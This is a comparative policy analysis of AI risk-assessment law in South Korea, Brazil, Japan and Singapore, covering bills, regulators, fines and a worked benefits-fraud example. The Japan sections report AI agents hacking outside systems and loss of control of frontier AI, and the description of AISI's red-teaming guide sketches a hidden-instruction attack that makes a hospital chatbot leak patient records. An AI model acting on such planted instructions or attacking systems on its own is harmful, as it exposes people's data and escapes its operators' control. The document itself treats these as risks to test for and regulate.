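On 6 November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential body that coordinates AI policy, adopted principles for future legislation. Under these principles, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law, or revise the rules made under it, before proposing a new statute, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). Defence and national security are exceptions because the Act does not cover them. The committee also allowed for separate laws where industry needs them quickly, such as on AI data centres.

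It was responding to a sharp rise in bills mentioning AI. Members of the present Assembly had introduced 477 in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous four-year term. According to ETNews, Ha Jung-woo, the committee's vice-chair, said the aim was consistency, so that companies could predict the rules and the public could feel secure.

For companies, the principles favour clarifying existing standards over adding duties. The government would still legislate quickly if misuse of AI posed a real danger to people's lives, bodies or basic rights that existing laws could not handle. The bills on agents and high-risk models amend the AI Basic Act, which is the form the principles prefer, but both would add duties. Their supporters will probably have to show that the danger has already materialised. That should be easier for cyberattacks than for the management of workers, so the labour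 bill may be the hardest to pass. The principles guide ministries but do not bind the Assembly, which can pass any of these bills.

### How strict should the law be?

MSIT describes its approach as the minimum necessary regulation. In September 2026, its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, rejected calls to slow AI development, arguing that a leading country can moderate its pace but one that is still catching up cannot. Bae also wanted brakes that work, according to *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지* (박, 2026). The enforcement system does not yet provide them, because it generally waits for serious harm before investigating.

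Park (2026), a law professor at Seoul National University who advised on the legislation, writes in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* that MSIT wanted a law quickly and also wanted authority over a new technology. According to Park, officials hinted informally that their main goal was a legal basis for promoting AI, and that they accepted regulation to win over activists and progressive lawmakers. Park's involvement in the legislation and long-standing support for separate rules in each sector may have influenced this account, but the Act's emphasis on industrial support is consistent with it.

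Civil society groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, wanted a law closer to the EU's, with outright bans on some uses. They did not get the bans, but they helped defeat a clause favoured by MSIT that would have made it a principle to allow AI first and regulate it later. South Korea's human rights commission recommended deleting that clause in 2023, and the Assembly eventually did. The day after the Act took effect, four groups said that it ignored citizens' safety and human rights.

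In September 2025, the commission also objected to postponing the Act's regulatory provisions. MSIT's grace period has since had much the same practical effect as a postponement, without changing the statute.

Park reports that large Korean platforms welcome the Act's support for AI but worry about its duties, while start-ups complain of the burden and say they are poorly prepared. American companies have lobbied through BSA, which asked MSIT in October 2025 to clarify how it would use its investigative powers and not to make outside certification compulsory. Park writes that the government weighed such views carefully, partly because of trade with the United States. ITIF wants the Assembly to narrow the Act's definitions and replace what it calls blunt regulatory triggers.

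Park's main objection is that the Act gives duties to the wrong companies. MSIT's rules sometimes treat a business that deploys AI as a "user", which can require a developer to protect a large bank or hospital that has more control over how the system works in practice. The people whom the bank or hospital judges receive less protection. In its action plan, finalized in February 2026, the Strategy Committee told MSIT to prepare amendments to correct such flaws. The committee modeled that instruction on a draft from a group that Park chaired.

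Clearer roles would help both sides of this debate, because companies could tell which duties were theirs and rejected applicants would know whom to hold responsible. But a company can still ignore its duties until MSIT sends an order, so clearer roles would not give activists the stronger protection they demand unless the ministry also began to investigate.

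## Preliminary and algorithmic impact assessments in Brazil's AI bill

Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, divides risk assessment into two stages. A company first makes a preliminary assessment of how risky its AI system is. If the system is high-risk, the company must carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, which examines how the system could affect people's fundamental rights and how to reduce any harm. In South Korea, by contrast, companies only have to make an effort to assess effects on rights.

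The preliminary assessment was also compulsory when the bill was introduced in 2023. The Senate made it optional for most systems before passing the bill in December 2024, and much of the debate in Brazil is about whether the algorithmic impact assessment can work without it.

### Where the bill stands

The Senate vote was unanimous. It followed almost 200 amendments and a deal between the parties, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). The official file, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), records that the bill reached the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025. A special committee of the Chamber held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, which the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025) has summarised.

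Progress has been slow since. The committee's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, is responsible for proposing the Chamber's version. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that Ribeiro agreed with the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, to deliver an opinion on 19 May 2026 for a vote on 27 May. Neither happened. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports that Motta told journalists on 9 June that the report was unfinished and that the Chamber still had to talk to the Senate. Those talks matter because the Senate must vote again on any changes the Chamber makes.

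Congress then postponed the vote until after the October elections. In early December, the Chamber passed a separate technology bill, which sets special antitrust rules for companies such as Meta and Amazon, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026). Ribeiro does not appear to have published an opinion, so the Senate's text is still the latest version.

A new Chamber takes office in February 2027. Under the Chamber's standing rules, bills from the Senate carry over to the new legislature, but special committees do not. If the current deputies do not vote on the bill before then, their successors will probably need a new committee and perhaps a new rapporteur.

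### The preliminary assessment, from duty to good practice

*Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, the original bill introduced by Senate president Pacheco (2023), required every AI system to go through a preliminary assessment before its supplier sold it or put it into service. A supplier that decided its system was not high-risk had to keep a record of how it reached that conclusion. If the authority later reclassified the system, the supplier could face penalties for a fraudulent, incomplete or untrue assessment.

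The Senate's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, kept the duty in drafts during 2024 but removed it in late November. Under Article 12 of the new text, a company "may" carry out a preliminary assessment. In the accompanying report, *Complementação de Voto*, Gomes rejected one senator's proposal to delete the assessment altogether, saying the procedure was important for sorting systems by risk. But he turned it into "a good practice instead of a legal obligation" when he partly accepted changes proposed by another senator, Mara Gabrilli, that mainly concerned health care.

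The Senate made further changes before the final vote, such as removing social media recommendation systems from the high-risk list, but the preliminary assessment stayed optional for most systems. The exception is general-purpose and generative AI, whose developers must carry out a preliminary assessment that covers the uses they can reasonably expect.

| Text | Preliminary assessment | When an impact assessment is due |
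|---|---|---|
| Original bill, May 2023 | Compulsory for every system | When the preliminary assessment finds high risk |
| Senate draft, mid-2024 | Compulsory | When the preliminary assessment finds high risk |
| Senate text, December 2024 | Good practice for most systems; compulsory for developers of general-purpose and generative AI | Whenever the system or its use is high-risk |
| Chamber of Deputies | No published text | No published text |

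The last column also changed. According to a presentation by CGI.br (2024), Brazil's internet steering committee, the mid-2024 draft made the duty to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment depend on the result of the preliminary assessment. A company that wrongly rated its own system as low-risk had no duty to go further until an official corrected the rating. Under the Senate text, the duty depends on what the system is and does, so a company cannot avoid it by skipping the preliminary assessment or getting it wrong.

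### How a company would classify its system

The bill assigns duties to developers, distributors and deployers. A deployer is anyone who uses AI in their own name or for their own benefit. This definition clearly covers a company that builds a model and uses it only in-house, while the South Korean Act leaves it open to dispute whether such a company is covered.

Any of these companies can carry out the preliminary assessment itself, before it sells or uses the system, and can ask the others for the information it needs. The bill does not prescribe a method beyond comparing the system with the categories in the law, and it does not provide for public participation at this stage.

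The bill bans some uses, including autonomous weapons and, with exceptions for policing, real-time face recognition in public places. Its high-risk list includes recruitment and dismissal, student selection, medical diagnosis, emergency calls, border control and access to essential services. Credit scoring was on the list in 2023 but had been removed by mid-2024. A lender would now have to determine whether credit counts as an essential private service, because the bill does not specify.

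A listed use is not high-risk if the AI is an intermediate tool that does not influence or determine the result, or if it performs a narrow procedural task. The first exception is fairly small because it does not cover tools that influence the result without determining it. Gomes also rejected an amendment that would have excluded AI in the courts whenever a human supervised it, arguing that supervisors can trust a system too much. His position is sounder than the human-review rule in South Korea's guidelines.

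Gomes was less convincing on scale. The draft let regulators consider large-scale use when adding systems to the list, and Gomes removed this criterion because most AI systems rely on large volumes of data. But the amount of data used to train a system is not the same as the number of people it affects. An error in software used by one clinic does less damage than the same error in software used by every public hospital in the country.

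Doing the optional assessment may help reduce any later penalty, and the company can use the result as evidence that it complied with the law. The company may also get priority when it applies for a conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the law's requirements. Regulators can demand to see a preliminary assessment or order a company to do one. They can also reclassify the system after giving the company notice and a chance to defend itself.

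### The algorithmic impact assessment

Developers and deployers that put a high-risk system on the market must complete the second stage before launch, each according to its role. They must also keep the assessment up to date throughout the system's life, at least whenever they change the system significantly.

At a minimum, the assessment must record the risks and benefits to fundamental rights, the measures taken to reduce the risks, and how well those measures work. The last requirement is valuable because it makes companies test their safeguards as well as list them. Regulators would set the rest of the method. The original bill was more detailed and required a functionally independent team with the necessary technical, scientific and legal knowledge.

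Developers must share the preliminary assessment and the impact assessment with the authorities. The conclusions of the impact assessment must be public, except for trade secrets, and regulation would settle the details. If a company later discovers a serious and unexpected risk to people's rights, it must immediately tell the authorities, the other companies in the supply chain and, where necessary, the people affected.

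Requirements for public participation have become much weaker. The 2023 bill required companies to consult interested parties, at least in a simplified way, when they updated an assessment. Under the Senate text, regulators decide which cases require public participation, and Gomes's report adds that it will take place after the fact. Consultation after launch can still lead to corrections, but it doesn't let people object before the system affects them.

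Public bodies have extra duties. They must publish the preliminary assessments of their high-risk systems and give citizens a human explanation and review of important decisions. If an impact assessment finds risks that a public body cannot eliminate or substantially reduce, the body must stop using the system. Brazil's bill does not define "substantially", but South Korea's law has no equivalent requirement to stop using a system.

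The bill requires public bodies to publish their preliminary assessments but makes the assessments optional, so a ministry that never carries one out has nothing to publish. The duty to publish arguably implies a duty to assess, but the Chamber could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that makes the preliminary assessment compulsory for public bodies.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

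The bill defines systemic risk as the potential adverse effects of a general-purpose and generative AI system with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. It sets no computing threshold, so a small model could qualify even if a much larger one did not. The developer decides in its preliminary assessment whether the impact is "significant", and can choose the answer that suits it as easily as under South Korea's condition on serious effects.

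Before releasing a model commercially, a developer that finds systemic risk must describe the model, document the tests it used to identify and manage foreseeable risks, and record the risks that remain. It must also use lawfully collected data, publish a summary of the training data, and write instructions that other companies can understand.

These duties mostly concern documentation, and the developer does not have to show that the remaining risks are acceptable. As in South Korea, developers do not have to test for particular dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to attack a power grid. The bill also exempts research, testing and development before release, except for tests in real-world conditions, so it would probably not cover a powerful model that a developer uses only for internal research.

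### The regulators and the fines

The bill would create the National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA), a network of regulators. Existing sector regulators, such as those for health or telecommunications, would decide which uses in their field are high-risk and receive and analyse impact assessments. A central authority would coordinate them without being their superior, issue general rules and publish the combined list of high-risk systems. It would also regulate activities that have no regulator of their own.

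The Senate wanted this central authority to be the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority. However, *Brazil's AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Barbieri Advogados, explains that only the executive may propose laws on the structure of the administration. The government therefore sent Congress a complementary bill, PL 6237/2025, in December 2025 that creates the SIA and names the ANPD as coordinator. Congress has to combine the two bills or pass both. If it passed only the Senate's bill, a court might strike down the provisions on the regulator.

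The ANPD is a reasonable choice because much of the work overlaps with what it already does. *Análise preliminar pela Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD)* (Machado, Anjos and colleagues, 2023), a study of the original bill, identifies several points where the bill interacts with the data protection law. A company that needs a data protection impact report could prepare it together with the algorithmic impact assessment. The ANPD has less experience with harms that do not involve personal data, such as a fault in the software that controls a water supply, and sector regulators would matter more in those cases.

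Fines could reach R$50 million (about $9 million) or 2% of annual revenue, according to FairNow's *What is Brazil AI Bill 2338/2023?*, a guide by a compliance software company. The original bill caps fines at R$50 million per infraction and, for private companies, at 2% of revenue. If both caps apply, a company with revenue of R$500 million could pay at most R$10 million, and every company with revenue above R$2.5 billion would face the same R$50 million limit. That limit is small for the largest AI developers, though it is more than 400 times the South Korean maximum. Regulators could also suspend a system, which a large company might fear more than the fine.

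The bill's requirements do not apply yet. The ANPD is running a regulatory sandbox in which three companies test AI products under its supervision until December 2026. Some sector regulators have made their own rules. Since 26 August 2026, for example, a Federal Council of Medicine resolution has required medical institutions that develop or buy AI to set up internal processes to ensure its safety and quality, according to TozziniFreire.

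### An example: detecting benefits fraud

Suppose a software company sells a fraud detection model to a federal agency that pays benefits to 2 million households, 20,000 of which are claiming fraudulently. In trials, the model flags 40,000 households, of which 15,000 are committing fraud and 25,000 are honest. It misses the other 5,000 fraudulent households. The agency plans to pause payments to every flagged household for about 45 days while an official checks the case.

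The company decides to do a preliminary assessment. The high-risk list includes AI that evaluates whether people qualify for public assistance, or whether to review, reduce or withdraw it. The company's model clearly influences the result, because a flag stops the household's money for six weeks, even though the company might argue that the model is an intermediate tool that only selects cases for an official to examine.

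Because regulators are to consider the probability and severity of harm, the company might also argue that harm is unlikely. It could truthfully say that the model is right about 98.5% of households, with only 30,000 errors in 2 million cases. That figure is high mainly because most households are honest and the model does not flag them. Five in eight of the households that would lose their payments have done nothing wrong. An honest assessor would conclude that the system is high-risk, but an assessor who wanted a different answer could write a respectable document to support it.

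In the second stage, the company examines the model and the agency examines how its staff will use it. They find that the model wrongly flags 4% of the 400,000 households with irregular incomes, such as seasonal workers' households, but less than 0.6% of the rest. The rights at stake include the rights to social assistance and equality. The benefit is the public money saved by finding 15,000 frauds.

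The company retrains the model to use average income over twelve months, and the agency agrees not to pause any payment until an official has confirmed the suspicion. In a new test, the model wrongly flags 12,000 households, down from 25,000, and misses 6,000 frauds, up from 5,000. Households with irregular incomes are still four times as likely as others to be wrongly flagged, down from seven times. Both record these results, and the agency must decide whether it has reduced the risk "substantially" or has to abandon the system.

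The company then shares both assessments with the authorities, and the agency publishes the preliminary one. It is less clear who should review them. The bill defines sector authorities as federal bodies that regulate particular areas of economic or government activity. In social assistance, that body might be the ministry responsible for the benefit. A ministry should not be the only reviewer of its own fraud system, so the ANPD would need to review the assessment too.

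A public agency that built its own model would have only a weak argument that it put nothing on the market and so owes no impact assessment. The bill counts making a system available to users free of charge as putting it on the market, and it imposes the public sector duties on top of its other duties. But it expressly requires public bodies to do an impact assessment only for biometric identification. The Chamber of Deputies should extend that express requirement to all their high-risk systems.

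### Rights groups, industry and the government

Rights groups want a compulsory first stage. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital rights organisations, regards the self-assessment as the way companies learn which duties they have, and supports heavier duties for riskier systems. The coalition had argued in its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei n° 2338/2023* (2023) that AI can reproduce structural discrimination unless companies take active responsibility from the design stage. The benefits example supports this, because seasonal workers could not easily discover from individual decisions that the model treated them worse as a group, but the company could find out with one test.

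These groups also object to how the text changed. Data Privacy Brasil's *The artificial intelligence legislation in Brazil* attributes several of the November 2024 cuts, including the removal of a provision that let workers take part in preparing impact assessments, to requests from the National Confederation of Industry. In December 2025 the coalition asked Ribeiro to release the Chamber's draft and allow time to study it, according to Transparência Brasil's *Open letter* (2025). The request was reasonable, given how much the Senate text changed in its last weeks.

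FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, accepts that the absence of a specific law creates legal uncertainty, and wants clear rules that promote innovation without compromising safety or fundamental rights. An article in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) warns that the bill could fail to provide the predictability it promises. Companies have some reason to worry, because the bill leaves the precise high-risk list, the method of assessment and many exemptions to regulators that would each write their own rules. Making the preliminary assessment optional does not solve that problem, because a company that is unsure of its status would still need to find out.

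Gomes defended the Senate text as more favourable to innovation, with much less supervision before launch and more after it, and contrasted it with a European approach that critics call disproportionate. The argument is fair for systems whose errors are easy to reverse, but weaker for a system that leaves a family without food money for six weeks, even if the money arrives later.

The government officially argues that Brazil needs rules to provide legal certainty, protect rights and encourage innovation, but its actions have made its position less clear. An opinion article in Brasil de Fato accused it of helping to dismantle the bill in November 2024, days after President Lula had called at the G20 for governance that limits AI's risks. A year later, the government sent Congress the bill on the regulator, without which the rest could hardly work. These actions suggest that the government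 wants a law but may not want a strict one.

### Does self-classification undermine the second stage?

In law, the Senate text protects the second stage, the algorithmic impact assessment, fairly well. A company with a high-risk system must produce an assessment even if it believes the system is not high-risk, and the authority can fine it for failing to do so. On this point, rights groups should prefer the Senate text to the 2023 bill, under which a mistaken self-assessment could postpone the duty.

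Under the 2023 bill, a company that classified its system as low-risk had to keep a record, which an inspector could request and check against the facts. The Senate text does not require a record, so nobody may notice if a company skips the preliminary assessment. The regulator can order one, but only if it knows that the system exists.

Making the assessment optional also creates poor incentives. A company that expects a harmless result has the most reason to do one, because it can show the document to customers and officials. A company that suspects its system is high-risk would be creating evidence against itself. The regulator might therefore receive few assessments of riskier systems, such as fraud detectors, and many of harmless ones, such as spelling checkers.

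Suppose an impact assessment costs R$300,000 and the company has revenue of R$100 million, and therefore faces a maximum fine of R$2 million. Based on these sums alone, the company saves money by skipping the assessment unless its chance of being caught and fined the full amount is above 15%. A regulator without a list of systems to check would struggle to catch and fine companies that often. The risk of suspension or a lawsuit would deter some companies, but mostly after someone had complained.

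Precise lists of high-risk systems from the sector regulators would help most. If the health regulator named the kinds of diagnostic software that are high-risk, a company would only have to look up its product, and a false classification would be hard to excuse. But regulators must first consult the public and study the lists' likely effects, so companies may have to classify their systems without them for the first year or two.

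The Chamber could close most of the gap without restoring the assessment for every system. It could require a short written classification only from companies that use AI for a listed purpose and conclude that it is not high-risk, and bring back the penalty for false or incomplete classifications. A spelling checker would need no paperwork. The seller of the fraud model would have to state in writing that the model is an intermediate tool, and the ANPD could check a sample of such claims each year.

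## Japan's duty to cooperate and its official guidance without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 does not require companies to assess risks, keep records or file reports, and it contains no fines. It requires them to cooperate with the government's AI measures, and the government sets out what it wants in non-binding plans and guidelines. This may soon change, because in November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill that would add safety duties and penalties for developers of the most capable AI.

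The government said Japan needed the Act because it was behind in developing and using AI and because many people were worried about the risks. In December 2024, an expert panel had advised the government to regulate only where it could not expect companies to act voluntarily, according to Jiji Press's *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024). The cabinet sent the bill to the Diet, Japan's parliament, on 28 February 2025. The Diet passed it three months later, and the whole Act has applied since 1 September 2025.

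### What the Act requires of a company

Article 7 is the only one of the Act's 28 articles that sets out what companies should do. According to Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), an unofficial English translation on a government website, it covers anyone who develops or provides products or services that use AI, or who uses AI in their business. A bank that screens loan applicants with its own model is clearly covered, whereas in South Korea the bank could argue that it does not "provide" AI.

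But Article 7 requires little of the bank. Businesses "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. They should also endeavour to use AI to become more efficient and to create new industries, which is the only thing the Act encourages them to do on their own initiative.

The law firm newsletter *日本の AI 法制* (One Asia Lawyers, 2026) points out that the duty to cooperate is worded more strongly than a duty of effort. But the duty requires nothing until the government adopts a measure that calls for cooperation. For example, Article 7 obliges developers to help if officials send them a questionnaire about their safety tests. Without such a request, a developer that has never tested its model has not broken the Act.

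Article 3 comes closest to mentioning risk. It states that improper development or use of AI could assist crime, leak personal information or infringe copyright, and it calls for transparency and "other necessary measures" without specifying who must take them. A developer therefore has no duty under the Act to find out whether its model is dangerous, though privacy law or the rules for its industry may require some checks.

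The Act does not mention foreign companies. The responsible minister told the lower house in April 2025 that it covers those that direct their business at Japan, for example by offering AI in Japanese.

### The power to investigate

Article 16 requires the government to gather information on AI trends, analyse cases in which improper development or use of AI has infringed people's rights, and use the findings to give companies guidance or advice.

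Unlike South Korea's Act, the article gives officials no power to compel a company. Officials can ask questions and recommend changes, but the company can decline.

Without penalties, the main threat left to companies is publicity. One Asia Lawyers cite press reports that the government was considering publicly naming companies in some cases. The Act does not mention this, and committees in both houses of the Diet asked officials to protect trade secrets and avoid heavy demands for information during investigations.

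### From the statute to company practice

The Act requires the government to adopt a basic plan for AI policy (Article 18) and guidelines for the proper development and use of AI (Article 13). Two ministries also publish more practical guidelines for businesses, which predate the Act.

| Document | Latest version | What it tells a company about risk | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Promotion Act | In full force since September 2025 | Cooperate with government measures | Yes, but without penalties |
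| AI Basic Plan | Second plan, 14 July 2026 | Little directly; it mainly sets tasks for government | No |
| Guideline under Article 13 | 19 December 2025 | Identify and assess the risk of criminal or other illegal misuse, and act on it | No |
| AI Guidelines for Business | Version 1.2, 31 March 2026 | Practical points and checklists for the whole life cycle | No |

The December 2025 guideline leaves each organisation to decide what is appropriate, given its role and the purpose of its AI, and deliberately sets no absolute standard. One Asia Lawyers list five subjects that businesses should address: governance, transparency, safety, continuity of service, and fair treatment of the people and companies whose data they use.

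Under the guidance's safety section, a company should identify and assess the risk that people will use its AI for crime or other illegal acts, and take countermeasures. It should also try to develop ways of marking AI output. This section does not expressly cover unintended harm, such as a diagnostic model missing a tumour. The governance section partly addresses such harm by recommending monitoring and evaluation throughout the system's life, with senior managers involved, but it does not name the harms to look for. South Korea's guideline for the largest models is more specific about how to rate each risk.

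The last step is an internal self-assessment. One Asia Lawyers suggest a sheet that records, for each of the five subjects, what the company does now, what is missing and what it will do next. A committee would review the sheet about once a year, and the company would not have to show it to anyone outside. A company could learn a lot by filling in the sheet carefully, but it could also rush through it in an afternoon.

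Officials have revised the guidance quickly in 2026. Version 1.2 of the business guidelines added the risks of AI agents and of AI that controls machines. Since August an expert group has been revising the guidelines' list of risks, but the papers officials prepared for its first three meetings are not public, according to the news report *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Companies that must later apply the list therefore cannot see how the group is drawing it up.

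*Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) came less than seven months after the first plan, of 23 December 2025. It warns of AI agents that could find weaknesses in computer systems, plan an attack and carry it out by themselves. The plan tells organisations to reduce this risk under senior management's leadership and to use highly capable AI to find and fix their own weaknesses sooner. It also commits the government to using Article 16 more flexibly and reviewing the Act continuously.

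### Japan's AI Safety Institute

The government opened the Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI) in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. The AI Promotion Act, passed more than a year later, does not mention AISI and so gives it no power to obtain a model or a test result. AISI has some influence on policy through its director, Akiko Murakami, who belongs to the expert panel that advises the government on AI strategy (Cabinet Office, minutes of the panel's first meeting, 2025).

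AISI is best known for two guides from September 2024. The evaluation guide lists ten aspects of a system that a company should examine, including harmful output, misinformation, fairness, privacy, security and robustness. It is written mainly for systems built on large language models. It helps a company decide what to test but does not set a passing score.

The guide to red teaming explains how to organise a simulated attack. The testers first write a risk scenario, which describes a harm, and then an attack scenario, which describes how someone could cause it. For a hospital chatbot, the harm might be the release of a patient's records, and the attack might be an instruction hidden in a document that the chatbot reads. Starting from the harm helps the testers avoid attacks that would not affect patients. They then carry out the attack, record the results and propose improvements.

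The institute also evaluates AI models itself. The first basic plan provided for more staff to do this, according to *Japan approves first AI Basic Plan to deliver trustworthy AI*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle News. More staff would help AISI evaluate models that anyone can download, but with closed models it has the same problem of access as its South Korean counterpart.

### The Hiroshima Process reports

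Japan led the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which in 2023 produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report publicly on an OECD website how they follow the code. Japan's December 2025 guideline refers companies to the code, so these reports are the nearest thing Japan has to a public record of risk assessment.

Companies answer a questionnaire with seven parts. The first covers how they identify and evaluate risks, such as whether they use red teams or outside experts. The others cover risk management and security, transparency, governance and incidents, how they mark AI content, safety research, and the wider public benefit of their work.

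The first reports appeared on 22 April 2025 and came from 19 organisations, seven of them Japanese. By December, 24 organisations had reported. Japanese companies thus responded well to a scheme their government had promoted, but adding five organisations in about eight months is slow for a framework open to developers worldwide.

In September 2025 the OECD published a preliminary review of the responses. The OECD found that many organisations used structured methods such as red teaming to evaluate risks, while tools for tracing AI content were less mature. The finding relies on self-reporting, because the OECD does not audit the reports. The organisations also volunteered to take part, and they probably have better practices than companies that did not.

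The questionnaire covers a company's general procedures. A developer can truthfully answer that it tests every model for help with cyberattacks without revealing how often its newest model gave such help. Article 32 of South Korea's act requires the results for a particular model, although only the ministry receives them.

Committees in both houses of the Diet asked the government to accept Hiroshima reports as far as possible under any future reporting duty, so that companies would not have to report the same information twice. A Hiroshima report could describe a company's safety organisation, but it could not replace a report on a new model or an accident.

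### What happened when companies refused

A working group of seven outside experts began reviewing the law on 28 October 2026. The group reported in its outline of 18 November that the government had used its power to investigate under Article 16 and that some businesses had not cooperated, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026).

The outline does not name the businesses, the subject of the inquiry or the number of refusals. The officials who prepared it wanted stronger powers, so they had a reason to mention the failures. Still, the prime minister's party had led the government that chose voluntary cooperation in 2025, so it had little reason to discredit its own law. At the group's first meeting, members said voluntary information-gathering worked in some areas but not in others, and one thought it might be time to make certain disclosures compulsory, as 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討*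 (2026) reports.

A high response rate could still leave the government without the information it needs. Suppose officials ask 20 developers for their test results after a cyberattack and 17 of them, or 85%, reply. If the attackers used a model from one of the other three, the officials have learned almost nothing about the attack. Refusals are likely to come from companies with something to hide or with little business in Japan, and the government most needs information about those companies.

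A second weakness members raised is that Article 16 refers to cases where someone's rights have already been infringed. They were unsure whether officials could use it to request a report when harm was only likely. The article's general wording on research arguably allows such a request, but a company unwilling to answer could dispute it.

### The case for persuasion

Speed is the best argument for Japan's approach. Japan issued its guideline about six months after its Act became law, whereas MSIT was still consulting on its notice for the largest models in August 2026, seven months after South Korea's Act took effect. Japanese officials can also add a newly discovered risk to a guideline without waiting for the Diet. The comparison slightly overstates Japan's advantage, because companies have less reason to contest a guideline that does not bind them.

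Supporters can also point to existing laws. Japan has rules on personal data, copyright and particular industries, and in April 2026 its economy ministry published a guide to civil liability for harm caused by AI. The guide distinguishes AI that assists people from AI that they rely on or that replaces them. Official guidance can have legal effects even without penalties. A company that ignored it and is sued over a faulty system may find it harder to persuade a judge that it took reasonable care.

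Members of the working group noted that industry laws regulate conduct close to the point where AI is used but leave the development and testing of models without rules. For example, a hospital regulator can act on a bad diagnostic tool, but no industry regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model that can help someone attack the hospital's network.

Concern for reputation probably influences large Japanese companies, which sell to other large companies and to the state. The seven Japanese reports under the Hiroshima Process are consistent with this. A foreign developer with few Japanese customers has less to lose, and someone who has already downloaded an open model has no relationship with the government to protect.

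The light approach was also meant to encourage the use of AI, but the evidence does not yet show whether it has. According to the second basic plan, the gap between Japan and other growing countries in AI use and private investment had widened by 2025. The Act came fully into force only in September of that year, so it is unlikely to have caused the gap or had time to close it.

### The turn towards binding rules

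On 11 November 2026, officials presented the working group with a draft under which binding rules would apply only to certain risks from AI above a certain level of performance. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover everything else. The outline of 18 November added detail, and on 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill that the government wants to complete and submit to the Diet early, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

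The risks are the use of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected AI behaviour that causes serious disorder. The bill would require providers of AI that poses these risks to take safety measures and report serious incidents, according to a Kyodo report relayed in IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026). The government could recommend changes and, if necessary, order them.

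The outline gives three reasons for the change of course: growing concern since the start of 2026 about AI-assisted attacks and unexpected behaviour, duties already in force in the EU and California, and the failed inquiry. The published accounts do not link the bill to any one event, including the 2026 incidents in which AI agents hacked outside systems. Those incidents probably still influenced the bill, because Kyodo reported that the enforcement powers would mainly address attacks and loss of control involving frontier AI, according to IT之家's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026).

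The government has not decided which models to cover. Officials showed the group the computing thresholds used in the EU and California, but at the first meeting a member argued that the compute needed would fall and that coverage should also depend on what models can do. Specialised services with little risk would probably be exempt. Foreign services would be covered if people in Japan used them to a certain extent. A company that only built a covered model into its own product would probably not have the developer's duties.

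The planned penalties resemble South Korea's and have the same weakness. The outline rejects direct punishment for what a company does or fails to do in developing or using AI, and would penalise it only for defying the government's requests, recommendations or orders. A developer that neglected its safety measures until an official noticed would face no penalty if it then complied. The outline also lists penalties for breaching the duty to report. If that duty includes reporting serious incidents unprompted, Japan would be stricter than South Korea, where MSIT must first issue an order.

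The outline contains no separate duty to assess risk. A company can hardly choose suitable safety measures without an assessment, and officials could request one under their new power to demand information, but they would have to know what to ask for and when. The bill would be stronger if its definition of safety measures included a written assessment, completed before release and available to AISI. The outline would also expand AISI's role in law.

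It would also leave out models that developers use only internally, if the Diet keeps the outline's focus on companies that provide AI services. One of the experts had pointed out that no rules cover the development stage, and this version would not add any.

Companies gave the working group different advice. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding rules for developers of the most advanced models, including a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept one another's evaluations. Google advised against rigid rules and any duty that applies before release, and wanted incident reports only for cases that had caused serious harm in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer owned by SoftBank, mainly wanted foreign rivals to face the same rules.

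Google's position would suit a government that mainly wants to respond to accidents. Officials would learn nothing about a dangerous model until someone had been hurt, which is the weakness members had already found in Article 16. A report every six months would reach officials earlier, but a developer can release several models in that time, so the bill would also need to require a report whenever a new model brings a serious new risk.

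## Singapore's voluntary testing tools and assurance pilots

Singapore has no general AI statute and, like Japan, relies on official guidance without penalties. It has put unusual effort into testing. The government has published free testing software and guides on what to test, matched companies with specialist testers and, since October 2026, accredited some of those testers. Companies do not have to use these tools or services, and officials often do not see the results.

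Josephine Teo, the minister responsible for digital policy, said in May 2024 that Singapore was "not starting at ground zero", because existing laws covered many harms from AI. According to Tech for Good Institute's *Assurance as Infrastructure*, the rest of the approach assumes that a general statute is less necessary if companies can demonstrate that they are trustworthy. A privacy law can punish a hospital whose chatbot leaks patients' records, for example, but it does less to make the hospital test the chatbot first, which is the stage the voluntary tools address.

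### AI Verify's principles and checks

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes Singapore's digital industries, launched AI Verify with the data protection commission in May 2022. IMDA made the software open source in June 2023 and extended the testing framework to generative AI in May 2025. Its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, now runs the project.

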